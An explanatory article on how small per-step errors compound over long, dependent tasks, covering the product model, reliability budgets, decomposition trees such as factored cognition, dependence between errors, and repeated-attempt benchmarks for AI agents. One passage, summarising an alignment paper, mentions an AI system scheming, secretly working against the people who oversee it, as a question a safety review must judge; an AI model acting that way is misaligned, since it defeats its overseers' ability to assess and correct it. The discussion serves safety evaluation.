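# How small errors multiply when a task is broken into many dependent steps

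## What is the product model, and where does it come up?

When a result depends on many steps, and any wrong step spoils it, small chances of error build into a large one. Engineers, safety analysts, philosophers of mathematics and AI researchers all meet this problem, often under the name of error compounding. They tend to start with the product model, which multiplies together the chances that the separate steps go right. If each of n steps has the same chance p of being right, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. Ten steps at 99% each give about a 90% chance of a right result, and a hundred give about 37%.

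Nobody disputes the multiplication. The hard part is knowing when it describes a real piece of work.

### A question in five parts

Suppose someone wants to know what it will cost to carpet two bedrooms. They can split the question into how much floor there is and what the carpet costs per square metre. The floor question splits again into the area of each bedroom. One room is 4 metres by 3, or 12 square metres, and the other is 5 by 3, or 15. Adding these areas answers the floor question, giving 27 square metres. The shop charges $20 per square metre, so multiplying 27 by 20 answers the original question, giving a cost of $540.

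This is a decomposition tree. A question is split into subquestions, which may be split again, and the answers pass back up the tree. Each question together with its answer is a node. The original question is the root, and the two room areas and the price are leaves because somebody answers them directly.

The bill is right only if the answers at all five nodes are right. Suppose the person measuring the second room reports 14 instead of 15. The people adding and multiplying work correctly from the numbers they are given, but they get 26 and a root answer of $520. Three of the five answers are now wrong, though only one person made a mistake. Per-step accuracy (p) therefore means the chance that a step is right given correct inputs, so the 26 does not count as an error by the person who added. The error rate (e) is the chance that a step is wrong given correct inputs, so e = 1 − p.

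The exponent n is the number of dependent nodes, which are the ones the root answer relies on. Here it is five, counting the final multiplication. If somebody also asked which colours the shop stocks, the tree would have a sixth node, but n would still be five. If each step is right 99% of the time, the root answer is right about 95% of the time. At 90% per step, this falls to about 59%.

### The assumptions behind the formula

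For any task, the chance that every step is right equals the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule of probability to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. If an agent passes one stage 90% of the time, and passes the next 80% of the time when it starts that stage from a clean state, it should pass both 72% of the time.

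Getting from there to pⁿ takes three assumptions:

1. Errors are independent. A step's chance of being right is the same however the other steps turned out, so one can measure the steps separately and multiply.
2. Error rates are equal, so a single p serves for every step.
3. Every error is fatal: any wrong step makes the root answer wrong, with no harmless slips and no later repairs.

The product model is easiest to correct when steps have different success rates, since one can multiply the separate rates instead of raising a single rate to a power. Errors that don't affect the final result and dependence between steps are more serious problems, because measuring each step more carefully on its own will not reveal them.

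Peng and colleagues call pⁿ a "null model", meaning a baseline for comparing results rather than a description of how agents behave. In their example, a coding agent has four separate repairs to make and succeeds at each 80% of the time when it tries that repair alone. Multiplying the four rates gives about 41%, so compounding alone could account for an agent that completes all four repairs in 41% of attempts. If it completed all four in only 10%, compounding would not explain the whole shortfall. Early edits might have damaged the code that later repairs build on, or the agent might have lost track of its goal.

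At a 1% error rate, a run of a hundred steps contains one error on average, but errors are unevenly distributed across runs, so about 37% of runs contain none. Another 37% contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% or so contain two or more. The product model counts any run with at least one error as a failure, regardless of how many errors it contains.

### Parts, procedures, proofs and text

The formula is also used well outside question-answering. Engineers know it as Lusser's law, which says that the reliability of a system whose parts work in series, so that any one failure stops the whole, is the product of the parts' reliabilities. Analysts of nuclear-plant safety break an operator's procedure into single actions, estimate the chance that a person gets each one wrong (the human error probability), and multiply probabilities along the sequence. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive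 Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace the argument for the lines of a mathematical proof back to David Hume, and note that at one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely to have failed than not. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, gave (1 − e)ⁿ as the chance that a language model's answer is correct when it is n tokens long, where tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model produces one at a time.

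Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, finds that the product model for generated text rests on the same three assumptions: a constant error rate, independent errors, and no recovery from a mistake. Miranda concludes that the algebra is valid but the error model can be contested, and this also applies to the other fields.

### Factored cognition

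AI researchers are interested in decomposition trees far larger than the one for a carpet bill. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, introduces them with a thought experiment. A person has a computer and 15 minutes. They can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but they probably can't answer a question from an unfamiliar branch of physics, because 15 minutes is too short to learn the field. Suppose this person can also hand out up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies are just as capable and motivated, and they also have 15 minutes each, but they run so fast that their answers come back at once. The person can clearly do a lot more with this help. Each assistant then gets 100 assistants of their own, and so on. Ought asks what such a tree could accomplish, and what it still couldn't do however large it grew.

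Mechanisms of this kind are called factored cognition. They break sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks, done by contributors who do not know the big picture. Ought uses "independent" to mean that a worker can do one task without following the others, whereas the product model assumes that the workers' *errors* are independent. Copies of a single person would presumably share that person's misconceptions, so their errors may not be independent.

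Such trees grow quickly. Two rounds of delegation give one person, 100 assistants and 10,000 assistants' assistants, or 10,101 workers. If each works for 15 minutes, together they do about 2,500 hours of thinking, more than a year of full-time work, within a quarter of an hour. If the root answer depended on all of them and each was right 99% of the time, then under the product model the chance of a right answer would be far less than one in a trillion. The accuracy a deep tree requires of each worker is therefore a practical constraint on the idea.

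Ought wanted to break thinking into small pieces because its mission was to apply machine learning to deliberation, which required data. The only concrete way it knew to get such data was to record people deliberating through explicit actions in narrow contexts. A model could learn to imitate those small actions, and applying the model repeatedly would produce long chains of reasoning. This approach is a central component of Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Amplification gives a person or a model many helpers, as in the thought experiment. Distillation trains a single fast model to imitate the whole group, and the cycle repeats with the new model as the helper.

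People who want to supervise capable AI may find it useful to break a task into pieces, because someone who could not judge a system's whole answer might still be able to judge each piece. But more pieces also create more places for a mistake to enter. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their method, which divides a task into separate calls to a language model, has as many possible points of failure as it has calls. They answer that small pieces also allow one to check and correct each step, which a single long call does not.

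*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI safety research in which the root question is whether a new AI system is safe. One subquestion might be how much a particular experiment reveals about whether the system is scheming, or secretly working against the people who oversee it. If a reviewer misjudges the experiment's importance, any overall assessment that cites it could be invalid. Decomposition is still useful, according to the paper, as long as each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the main task.

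EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an early small-scale trial of factored cognition with GPT-3, a 2020 language model now long outdated. The model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. When GPT-3 had to give the answer directly, it was right 15% of the time on expressions with one level of nesting, 4% with two and 2% with three. When it worked through the expression one step at a time, it was right 66%, 39% and 17% of the time. Splitting the task helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell as the number of steps grew. EleutherAI often saw a single mistake in one step carry through to the final answer.

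Accuracy also fell more steeply than simple compounding would produce. If each added level had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the first, accuracy would have been about 44% at two levels and 29% at three. EleutherAI suspected that the individual steps had become too complex for the model as the expressions grew. If so, the assumption that every step has the same error rate fails. Garbled output, mostly from unbalanced brackets, rose from under 5% of responses to 46%.

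In a second experiment, each function called the previous one several times, so the number of steps grew exponentially with depth. Accuracy dropped from 22% to 6% to 1%. The exponent in the product model is the number of dependent steps, which can be large in a branching tree even when the tree is only three levels deep.

### A flawless run and a correct answer

In a flawless run, every step is correct. The final answer can be correct even if some steps are wrong. If the two bedrooms come back as 13 and 14 square metres, two leaves are wrong, but the total is still 27 and the bill is still $540. If the root question is only whether the job will cost less than $600, an area of 14 for the second room leads to $520, and the answer is still yes. An error like that, which never affects the root answer, is inconsequential. A recoverable error is one that a later step repairs, as when the person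 adding the areas notices that a room of 5 metres by 3 cannot have an area of 14 and corrects it. A fatal error makes the root answer wrong.

Strictly, pⁿ is the chance that every step is correct. If the task was split soundly, a run with no errors ends in the right answer. (If the shop also charges for fitting and the split leaves that out, five correct nodes will still produce the wrong bill.) Runs with errors can also end in the right answer, so with a sound split the chance of a right answer is at least pⁿ and can be much higher. If half of all errors were harmless, a hundred steps at 99% would end in a right answer about 61% of the time instead of 37%.

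Published accuracy figures can refer to either quantity. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had language models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Their "task accuracy" is the share of runs with no mistake at any point. Their "step accuracy" counts a step as correct if the model updates its total correctly, even if the total it started from was already wrong, just as the person who got 26 had added correctly. They derive pᵗ for t steps by assuming that models never correct themselves, but acknowledge that real models may. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, compare the product with success on the full task, and note that an agent can beat the prediction by using feedback or recovering from mistakes.

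In some tasks the two quantities are nearly equal. Meyerson and colleagues tested their system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes just over a million moves, and the team required every move to be correct. They estimate that a system with a 1% error rate would be expected to fail after about a hundred moves. They acknowledge that large real-world tasks might succeed despite a few errors, but say they chose a task where any error means failure because it forces a designer to deal with every kind of error that a long run is likely to produce.

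## How reliable must each step be?

Anyone planning a long task can use the product model in reverse, starting with the accuracy they want in the final answer and working out how reliable each step must be. If all n steps have to go right, and each does so with probability p, then the final answer is right with probability R = pⁿ. Each step therefore needs p = R^(1/n), the nth root of R. Engineers divide a reliability target among the parts of a machine in the same way. *MIL-HDBK-338B*, a US military reliability handbook from 1998, gives the example of a communication system with a transmitter, a receiver and a coder, all of which have to work. For the whole system to work with probability 0.729, each part must work with probability 0.90, the cube root of 0.729.

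The permitted error rate is therefore 1 − R^(1/n), and for long tasks a simpler expression is nearly exact. Taking natural logarithms of pⁿ = R gives n ln p = ln R. When e is small, ln p is very close to −e, so

e ≈ −ln R / n.

The top of this fraction is about 0.69 for a root accuracy of 50%, 0.105 for 90% and 0.010 for 99%. The table shows the highest error rate per step that meets each target.

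| Dependent steps (n) | 50% at the root | 90% at the root | 99% at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% (1 in 15) | 1.0% (1 in 95) | 0.10% (1 in 995) |
| 100 | 0.69% (1 in 145) | 0.11% (1 in 950) | 0.010% (1 in 9,950) |
| 1,000 | 0.069% (1 in 1,440) | 0.011% (1 in 9,490) | 0.0010% (1 in 99,500) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 99.5 million |

To keep the same overall success rate, a task with ten times as many steps needs about a tenth of the error rate per step. Raising the target for the whole task from 90% to 99% means cutting the per-step error rate by roughly another factor of ten.

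People do attempt tasks in the bottom row, such as the million-move Towers of Hanoi puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues gave their system. The system got every move right by having several model calls vote on each one, which made the error rate per move much lower than a single call's.

### Sharing out the errors

Steps don't all have to be equally reliable. *MIL-HDBK-338B* warns that giving every part the same target ignores how hard each part is to make reliable, and describes a method that allows more failures in parts with higher predicted failure rates. In its example, three parts have predicted failure rates of 3, 1 and 4 per thousand hours, and the system must run for 20 hours with 90% reliability. The method sets reliability targets of 96%, 99% and 95% for the three parts, respectively. Someone splitting up a question could likewise allow more errors in the difficult judgements and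 fewer in the arithmetic.

A simple way to keep such a budget is to add up the steps' error rates. In *Odds Law*, a theoretical paper on building reliable problem-solvers out of unreliable ones, Aksu (2026) proves that a chain's accuracy is at least one minus this sum, even if the errors are not independent. If the error rates of a hundred steps add up to 10%, the final answer is right at least 90% of the time.

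Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, apply this kind of budget to language models that check each intermediate result, keep it if it passes and try again if it fails. Allowing more retries does not lower the error rate among results that pass. To guarantee a failure rate of at most δ over N steps, that error rate must be below 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N), the same nth-root rule as before. Given enough retries, it is also sufficient to keep N times the error rate below δ, which is a simpler rule. Liu and colleagues call their threshold a worst-case guarantee, since a system that can repair its mistakes later may succeed with less accurate steps.

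The failure budget must also cover steps that run out of attempts. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all candidates, and one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the task succeeds at least 95.6% of the time. Wrong results that pass the check lower the success rate by about 2 percentage points, and steps that run out of attempts lower it by slightly more.

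Adding error rates gives a good estimate only while n × e is small. At an error rate of 0.01%, addition predicts a loss of 10 percentage points over a thousand steps, and the product model gives 9.5. Over ten thousand steps, addition predicts that no run succeeds, but the product model gives 37%, because some runs have several errors and others have none. Root accuracy is approximately exp(−ne), where exp(x) means 2.718… raised to the power x. The loss grows almost in proportion to ne until ne reaches about 0.1, but clearly more slowly by the time ne is 1, which is one expected error per run. Accuracy then falls to 14% at two expected errors and 5% at three.

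### How long a task a given accuracy can sustain

The same equation can be solved for the number of steps. Sinha and colleagues define a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate drops to a chosen level s. Under the assumptions of the product model, they derive

H = ln s / ln p.

If each step has an error rate of e, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 0.69/e steps without a mistake. For a model that gets 99% of steps right, that is 69 steps. The same model can complete only about 10 steps with 90% success, and a single step with 99% success. The ratios between these step counts are the same at any per-step accuracy, so making each step more accurate increases all of them in proportion.

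Halving the error rate e doubles the horizon, because e is in the denominator. Suppose a model's accuracy per step improves from 99.0% to 99.5%. On a test of a thousand separate one-step questions, it gets about five more right, a difference that could be due to chance. But its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 138, and its chance of completing 200 dependent steps without an error rises from 13% to 37%.

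The same gain in accuracy also extends the 50% horizon further when accuracy is already high. Going from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, while going from 99.8% to 99.9% adds nearly 350.

### Pessimistic and optimistic readings

Pessimists hold the accuracy of each step fixed and lengthen the task. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did this in remarks reported by Computer Weekly. He said that if a model has a 1% error rate and plans over 5,000 steps, the error compounds "like compound interest" until it is random whether the answer is correct. Under the product model, the chance of a flawless run is far worse than random, at about 1 in 10²². An even chance would require an error rate of about 1 in 7,200 per step.

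In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) ran nine language models, mostly from 2024, on artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. In 28 of 36 model-task pairings, a curve of the form pⁿ fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. No model had perfect per-step accuracy on any non-trivial task, and Mittal concludes that collapse is mathematically certain on a long enough task.

The certainty of failure on a sufficiently long task depends on the product model being right, and such a task could be very long. An error rate of one in a billion also guarantees eventual failure, but the chance of finishing without an error would fall to 50% only after about 700 million steps. Mittal's data also do not fit a constant p, since average per-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. The agents rarely recovered from a first mistake, so part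 of this fall may come from runs that had already gone wrong, rather than from a growing risk in runs still on track.

Sinha and colleagues take the optimistic approach of fixing the success rate, here at 50%, and working out how accurate each step must become for the number of steps completed at that rate (the 50% horizon) to keep doubling. For horizons of one, two, four and eight steps, the required accuracies are 50%, 71%, 84% and 92%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, but going from 64 steps to 128 requires only about half a point. Progress would therefore appear to stall on a test of single steps while the length of feasible tasks was still growing exponentially.

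Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that each additional "nine" of reliability, as in going from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in those years. Karpathy was talking about whole products, but if the same pattern held for single steps, each nine would make the task that a system has a 50% chance of finishing about ten times longer, from 7 steps to 69 to 693. Task length would then grow exponentially with effort.

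*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) draws a gloomier conclusion from the horizon formula, using it to set how often a person must check an AI system's work. If each step is 99% reliable and each stretch of work between checks must be right 90% of the time, the person has to check every 10 steps. For a fixed per-step accuracy, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length of the task. But by the same formula, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would cut the number of checks about tenfold.

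Accuracy on single steps may not carry over to sequences, which is a more serious problem for the optimists. *h1* (2025) reports that a model solved 82.8% of grade-school mathematics problems one at a time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives an expected 68.5% for two problems in sequence and 56.8% for three, but the model managed only 35.1% and 20.1%. *h1* concludes that better single-step accuracy may not be enough, and that models also need training on long sequences.

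### How the requirement grows in a tree

In a decomposition tree, n grows quickly with depth. If every question above the leaves splits into b subquestions, and the leaves are d levels below the root, the tree has 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1) nodes. With b = 3 and d = 5, there are 364 nodes, two-thirds of them leaves. If the root answer depends on them all and should be right 90% of the time, each node can have an error rate of at most 0.105/364, which is about 0.03%, or one error in roughly 3,500 answers.

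| Levels below the root (b = 3) | Nodes | Permitted error rate for 90% at the root | Root accuracy if each node is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.6% | 96% |
| 2 | 13 | 0.81% | 88% |
| 3 | 40 | 0.26% | 67% |
| 4 | 121 | 0.087% | 30% |
| 5 | 364 | 0.029% | 2.6% |

Each new level roughly triples the number of nodes, so the permitted error rate shrinks to about a third of its previous value. Aksu describes root accuracy as falling doubly exponentially with depth, because the number of nodes grows exponentially with depth and accuracy falls exponentially with the number of nodes. Aksu gives an example with weak workers, again with three subquestions per node. Leaves are right 55% of the time, and each node above them combines its inputs correctly 90% of the time. The root answer is right 15% of the time with one level below it, 0.3% with two, and less than once in ten million with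 three.

A shallow tree can require workers to be just as reliable if it is wide. For the root answer to be right 90% of the time, each of the 10,101 workers in Ought's thought experiment could be wrong only about once in 96,000 tasks.

Counting one step per node may also understate how reliable each step must be. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) gives separate probabilities to splitting a question correctly and to merging the answers correctly, then multiplies both by the accuracies of the parts. In the 364-node tree, 121 nodes split their question, so counting each split as a separate step raises the total to 485 and lowers the permitted error rate from 0.029% to 0.022%.

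The node count can overstate the requirement if some branches are alternatives. Nicolini's *Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems* distinguishes branches that must all succeed from branches where only one must. If three workers try different approaches to the same question and somebody can reliably pick out a correct answer, the extra branches raise accuracy. The formulas above apply only to branches that must all succeed.

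### Trees of random size

Real trees are rarely so regular. Nicolini points out that when a language model decides at each node whether to answer directly or split the question further, the tree's size and shape are random, so its reliability has to be an average over all possible trees.

Putting the average tree size into the product model underestimates average accuracy. Suppose half of all questions need 10 nodes and the other half need 190, for an average of 100. At 99% accuracy per node, a tree of 100 nodes gives the right answer 37% of the time. The small trees do so 90% of the time and the large ones 15%, which averages to 53%. This average is higher because p^N drops steeply at first as the size N grows and then flattens, so small trees gain more accuracy than large trees lose. Because of this convexity, average accuracy is always at least p raised to the average size. The average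 could still mislead someone who mostly asks questions that need large trees.

For some random trees, the average root accuracy has an exact formula. Suppose each node independently draws its number of children from the same distribution. Let f(x) be the average of x raised to the number of children, and let G(z) be the average of z raised to the total number of nodes. *Sandpile Economics* (2026) gives the equation G(z) = z·f(G(z)) for branching processes. If each step is right with probability p, the average root accuracy is G(p). The equation then means that a node's answer is right if its own step and all its children's answers are right.

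For example, suppose each node splits in two 49% of the time and otherwise answers directly. The average tree has 50 nodes, and a tree of exactly that size would be correct about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Solving the equation gives a higher average accuracy of 88%, because just over half of the trees have only one node and a few very large ones pull up the average size. If nodes had more than one child on average, some trees would never stop growing, which is one reason designers usually cap the depth or the budget.

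All this assumes that p is the same in small trees and large ones, but harder questions may need larger trees and also have less reliable steps. Suppose the 10-node trees never contain an error and the 190-node trees have an error rate of 0.2% per node. Per-step accuracy averaged over questions is then 99.9%, and the product model gives 90% for the average size of 100 nodes. The true average is 84%, so the shortcut overestimates accuracy in this case.

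## What changes when errors are not independent?

The product model multiplies rates that someone has measured on separate steps. The exact chance of a flawless run instead multiplies each step's chance of being right given that all earlier steps were right. If A₁ stands for "step 1 is right", A₂ for "step 2 is right" and so on, then

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

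This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the steps influence each other. Miranda likewise writes the probability of a generated text as the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The calculation requires independence only if it replaces each step's conditional rate with a rate from a separate test.

### After the first error

Each factor in the chain rule is the chance of getting a step right given no earlier mistakes, so a model's behaviour after its first mistake does not affect its chance of a flawless run. Suppose two models each have a 99% chance of getting a step right until their first error. After that, one stays at 99% and the other drops to 50%. Both have a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

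Measuring the second model's per-step accuracy by counting correct steps across whole runs makes it look far worse. Its average over 100 steps is 81%, which would put the chance of a flawless run at 0.81¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. This estimate is wrong because the average includes steps from runs that had already failed. Experiments on long sequences have found that some language models do err more after earlier errors. This affects whether a run can recover and still reach the right answer, but not whether it was flawless.

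### How far dependence can move the result

Aksu's lower bound on the chance of a flawless run, 1 minus the sum of the steps' error rates across all runs, applies even if we don't know how the errors are related. Every run that isn't flawless contains at least one error, so there can't be more of these runs than errors. The chance of a flawless run is also at most the accuracy of the least accurate step, because that step must be right in every flawless run.

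For 100 steps at 99% each, these bounds are 0% and 99%, and both can occur. Suppose 100 workers each receive one of 100 files at random, and exactly one file is corrupt. Each worker has a 99% chance of getting a good file, but the team never gets a full set. If instead one team in a hundred receives only corrupt files and the rest receive only good ones, each worker still has a 99% chance of getting a good file, and the team has a 99% chance of getting a full set. The product model's 37% is one possible value between these bounds.

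The range of possible success rates is narrower when few errors are expected, and most of it lies above the product. For 100 steps at 99.9%, the lower bound is 90%, the product is 90.5% and the upper bound is 99.9%. Dependence could therefore lower the success rate by at most half a percentage point, but could raise it by more than nine. When the steps' error rates add up to a small total, dependence can lower the chain's success rate only slightly.

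The lower bound can also rule out dependence as the only explanation for a low success rate. The model in *h1* got 17.2% of single problems wrong. At that error rate, it would solve at least 65.6% of two-problem chains under any pattern of dependence, but it solved only 35.1%. The model must have been less accurate on the individual problems when they came in a chain.

### When the product is a lower bound

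Positive dependence means that success or failure at one step makes the same outcome more likely at others. Esary, Proschan and Walkup gave a precise version of this idea in a 1966 report for Boeing's research laboratories, *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) developed the general theory.

Consider scores that are calculated from which steps are right and that never fall when a wrong step becomes right. The steps are "associated" if every two such scores have a covariance of zero or more. Roughly, this means the two scores tend to be high in the same runs.

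The product bound follows from a particular choice of scores. Let F be X₁, and let G be X₂X₃…Xₙ, which equals 1 only if all the remaining steps are right. Non-negative covariance means that the average of F × G is at least the average of F times the average of G, so

P(all n steps right) ≥ P(step 1 right) × P(steps 2 to n all right).

Repeating this split for each remaining step leaves the product of the separate accuracies on the right-hand side. So for associated steps, the product model is a lower bound on the chance of a flawless run.

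Checking the steps two at a time is not enough to establish association. Suppose three steps are each right half the time, but the number of right steps in a run is always zero or two. Every pair of steps is then independent. The product model gives a 12.5% chance that all three are right, but they never are.

Esary and colleagues prove two facts that give a more useful test. Independent variables are associated, and so are any quantities that never fall when those variables rise. Suppose success at each step depends on how easy the task is, how clear the instructions are, and luck at that step, all independent of one another. The steps are associated as long as no factor helps at one step and hurts at another. A shared time limit could break this condition, because extra time spent getting one step right leaves less for the others.

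With negative dependence, the product can instead be an upper bound. Joag-Dev and Proschan study this case in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, and one of their examples is sampling without replacement. The team with exactly one corrupt file also has negative dependence, because if one worker has the bad file, nobody else does.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Differences in difficulty between tasks are a simple source of positive dependence. Suppose a model gets every step right on half of all tasks, and gets each step right 98% of the time on the other half. Its average per-step accuracy is 99%, so if errors were independent, its success rate over 100 steps would be 37%. But it succeeds on all the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, for an average of 57%.

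Within any one task, the errors are still independent. Pooling the tasks makes the errors dependent, because a correct step is evidence that the task is easy, and the next step is then more likely to be correct.

| Steps completed | Product model at 99% | Half easy, half hard | Error rate at the next step, if none so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 0.90% |
| 50 | 61% | 68% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% | 0.23% |
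| 200 | 13% | 51% | 0.03% |

The last column is a hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of work given no failure so far. It starts at 1% and falls as the run gets longer, even though the error rate on each task stays constant. Runs on hard tasks, which have a 2% error rate, tend to fail sooner, so the runs still free of errors are increasingly on easy tasks. Any mixture of different constant hazard rates produces this pattern, so a falling hazard rate in data on AI agents is not enough to show that the agents become more reliable as they work.

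The product model and the mixture model are hard to tell apart on short tasks. The success rate falls to 80% at 22 steps under the product model and at 25 steps under the mixture. It falls to 50% at 69 steps under the product model but never drops that low under the mixture.

Shared difficulty also makes the average accuracy harder to measure. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but accounting for their grouping into only 20 tasks gave 7.3. More attempts at the same tasks would not have removed most of this uncertainty. Similarly, an estimate of per-step accuracy based on thousands of steps can be less precise than it seems if those steps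 come from a handful of tasks.

### Chains and backups

Positive dependence helps when every step must succeed, but it hurts when several workers back each other up. The backup fails only if all the workers fail, and Esary and colleagues show that for associated variables the chance of this is at least the product of the separate failure rates. Multiplying those rates can therefore underestimate the risk of failure.

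Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and workers make no errors on the easy ones and have a 20% error rate on the hard ones, for an average of 10%. If three workers each do one step of a chain, and the steps are either all easy or all hard, this dependence raises the chance that all three are right from 73% to 76%. If the three workers instead answer the same question as backups for each other, it raises the chance that all three are wrong from 0.1% to 0.4%.

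Many real systems combine chains with redundancy. The million-move Towers of Hanoi system, for example, used a vote among several model calls to choose each move in a long chain. Esary and colleagues give a lower bound on the reliability of such systems. For each minimal set of parts whose joint failure would stop the system, they calculate the probability that at least one part works. If the parts are associated, the system's reliability is at least the product of these probabilities.

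In a chain of ten steps with three backup workers at each, every such set is the three workers at one step. In the example above, at least one of them is right 99.6% of the time, so the bound for the chain is 96%, assuming that someone can always pick out a right answer. A planner who treated the three workers as independent would use 99.9% for each step and expect 99% for the chain. The chain would fail about four times as often as the planner expected. To avoid this error, the planner can measure how often all the backups at each step fail together, and multiply the resulting success rates across the steps.

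### Evidence from repeated attempts

AI researchers have measured both effects by giving an agent the same task several times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on simulated customer-service conversations and introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k separate attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The attempts are treated like steps in a chain, where every one must succeed. An older measure, pass@k, treats them like backups, because it is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

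The attempts do not affect each other, so any dependence in the pooled results comes from the task they share. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability ρ, its pass^k on that task, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is ρᵏ. Averaging ρᵏ over tasks gives a higher result than averaging ρ first and then raising that average to the power k, unless all tasks are equally hard or k is 1. Milletarì and Kundu therefore advise computing pass^k for each task and then averaging.

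GPT-4o, the best agent in the original *τ-bench* tests, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt. If attempts were independent and every task had the same success rate, the agent would succeed on all eight of eight attempts about 2% of the time (0.61 to the eighth power). Its measured rate, called pass^8, was just under 25%. Yao and colleagues presented this steep drop from 61% as a sign of inconsistency, but 25% is still more than ten times the rate expected under those assumptions.

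Newer models show the same gap. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a harder set of *τ-bench* tasks built around a bank's 698 internal documents. A later update, Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, put GPT-5.5 at the top of the leaderboard, with 37.4% success on one attempt and 20.6% on four out of four. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be 2%. The gap persists when models are usually right. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single attempts and 87.8% on four out of four, where independence would give 69%.

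*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports pass^k for every k from one to eight, which lets us calculate a hazard rate, the chance that a model fails its next attempt at a task after succeeding on all the earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 31% of first attempts. The rate fell to 13% after one success and to only about 2% after seven. The runs were independent, so the model could not have learned from its earlier attempts. The hazard rate fell because the tasks it had not yet failed were the ones that were easy for the model.

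*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, in which 18 models made 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked whether the company's records were exactly correct after each attempt. The table compares three of the models.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Product model for 20 out of 20 | Tasks passed 20 out of 20 times | Tasks never passed |
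|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.03% | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.002% | 45.6% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 0.001% | 13.4% | 6.1% |

If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each of these models would fail all 20 attempts on fewer than one in ten million tasks. In fact, Claude Opus 5 failed all 20 on about a fifth of the tasks.

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but Astra's successes are concentrated on fewer tasks. In 20 attempts at each task, Kimi solved 94% of the tasks at least once, against 71% for Astra. Kimi would be the better choice for someone who can retry and recognise a correct result, while Astra would be better for someone who needs the same kind of task done correctly every time.

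Some of the shared failures may come from faulty tasks, which can make every attempt fail however capable the agent is. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* removed tasks with problems such as wrong answer keys or impossible requests, leaving only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. But faulty tasks could not explain most of the gap in Li and colleagues' results. Even if all 106 tasks that Claude Opus 5 never passed were faulty, its success rate on the rest would be 84%, and the product model would give a 3% chance of 20 successes in a row. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on 60% of those remaining tasks.

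Measuring dependence across repeated attempts at a task probably overstates the dependence between its steps. Two attempts at changing the same booking involve the same records, rules and pitfalls, whereas looking up a booking and calculating a refund may have little in common except that the same model does both. Measuring how much dependence affects a real chain requires running that chain.

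## What counts as a step, and does finer splitting help?

The product model uses the number of steps, n, and the error rate per step, e, and both depend on what counts as a step. In the carpet example, finding a bedroom's area was one step, but it could also be three: measure the length, measure the width and multiply. If people get the area right 97% of the time, and the three smaller steps are equally reliable, each must be right about 99% of the time. The work is the same, but n has risen from 1 to 3 and e has fallen from 3% to about 1%.

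If the chance of error depends only on the amount of work, splitting a task more finely doesn't change its overall chance of success. Cutting every step in half doubles the number of steps, n, and raises each step's chance of success from p to √p, so the overall chance is (√p)²ⁿ = pⁿ, the same as before. Ten steps at 99% and twenty half-sized steps at 99.5% both give about 90%. To predict the outcome of a long task from an error rate of "1% per step", you need to know how much work a step contains.

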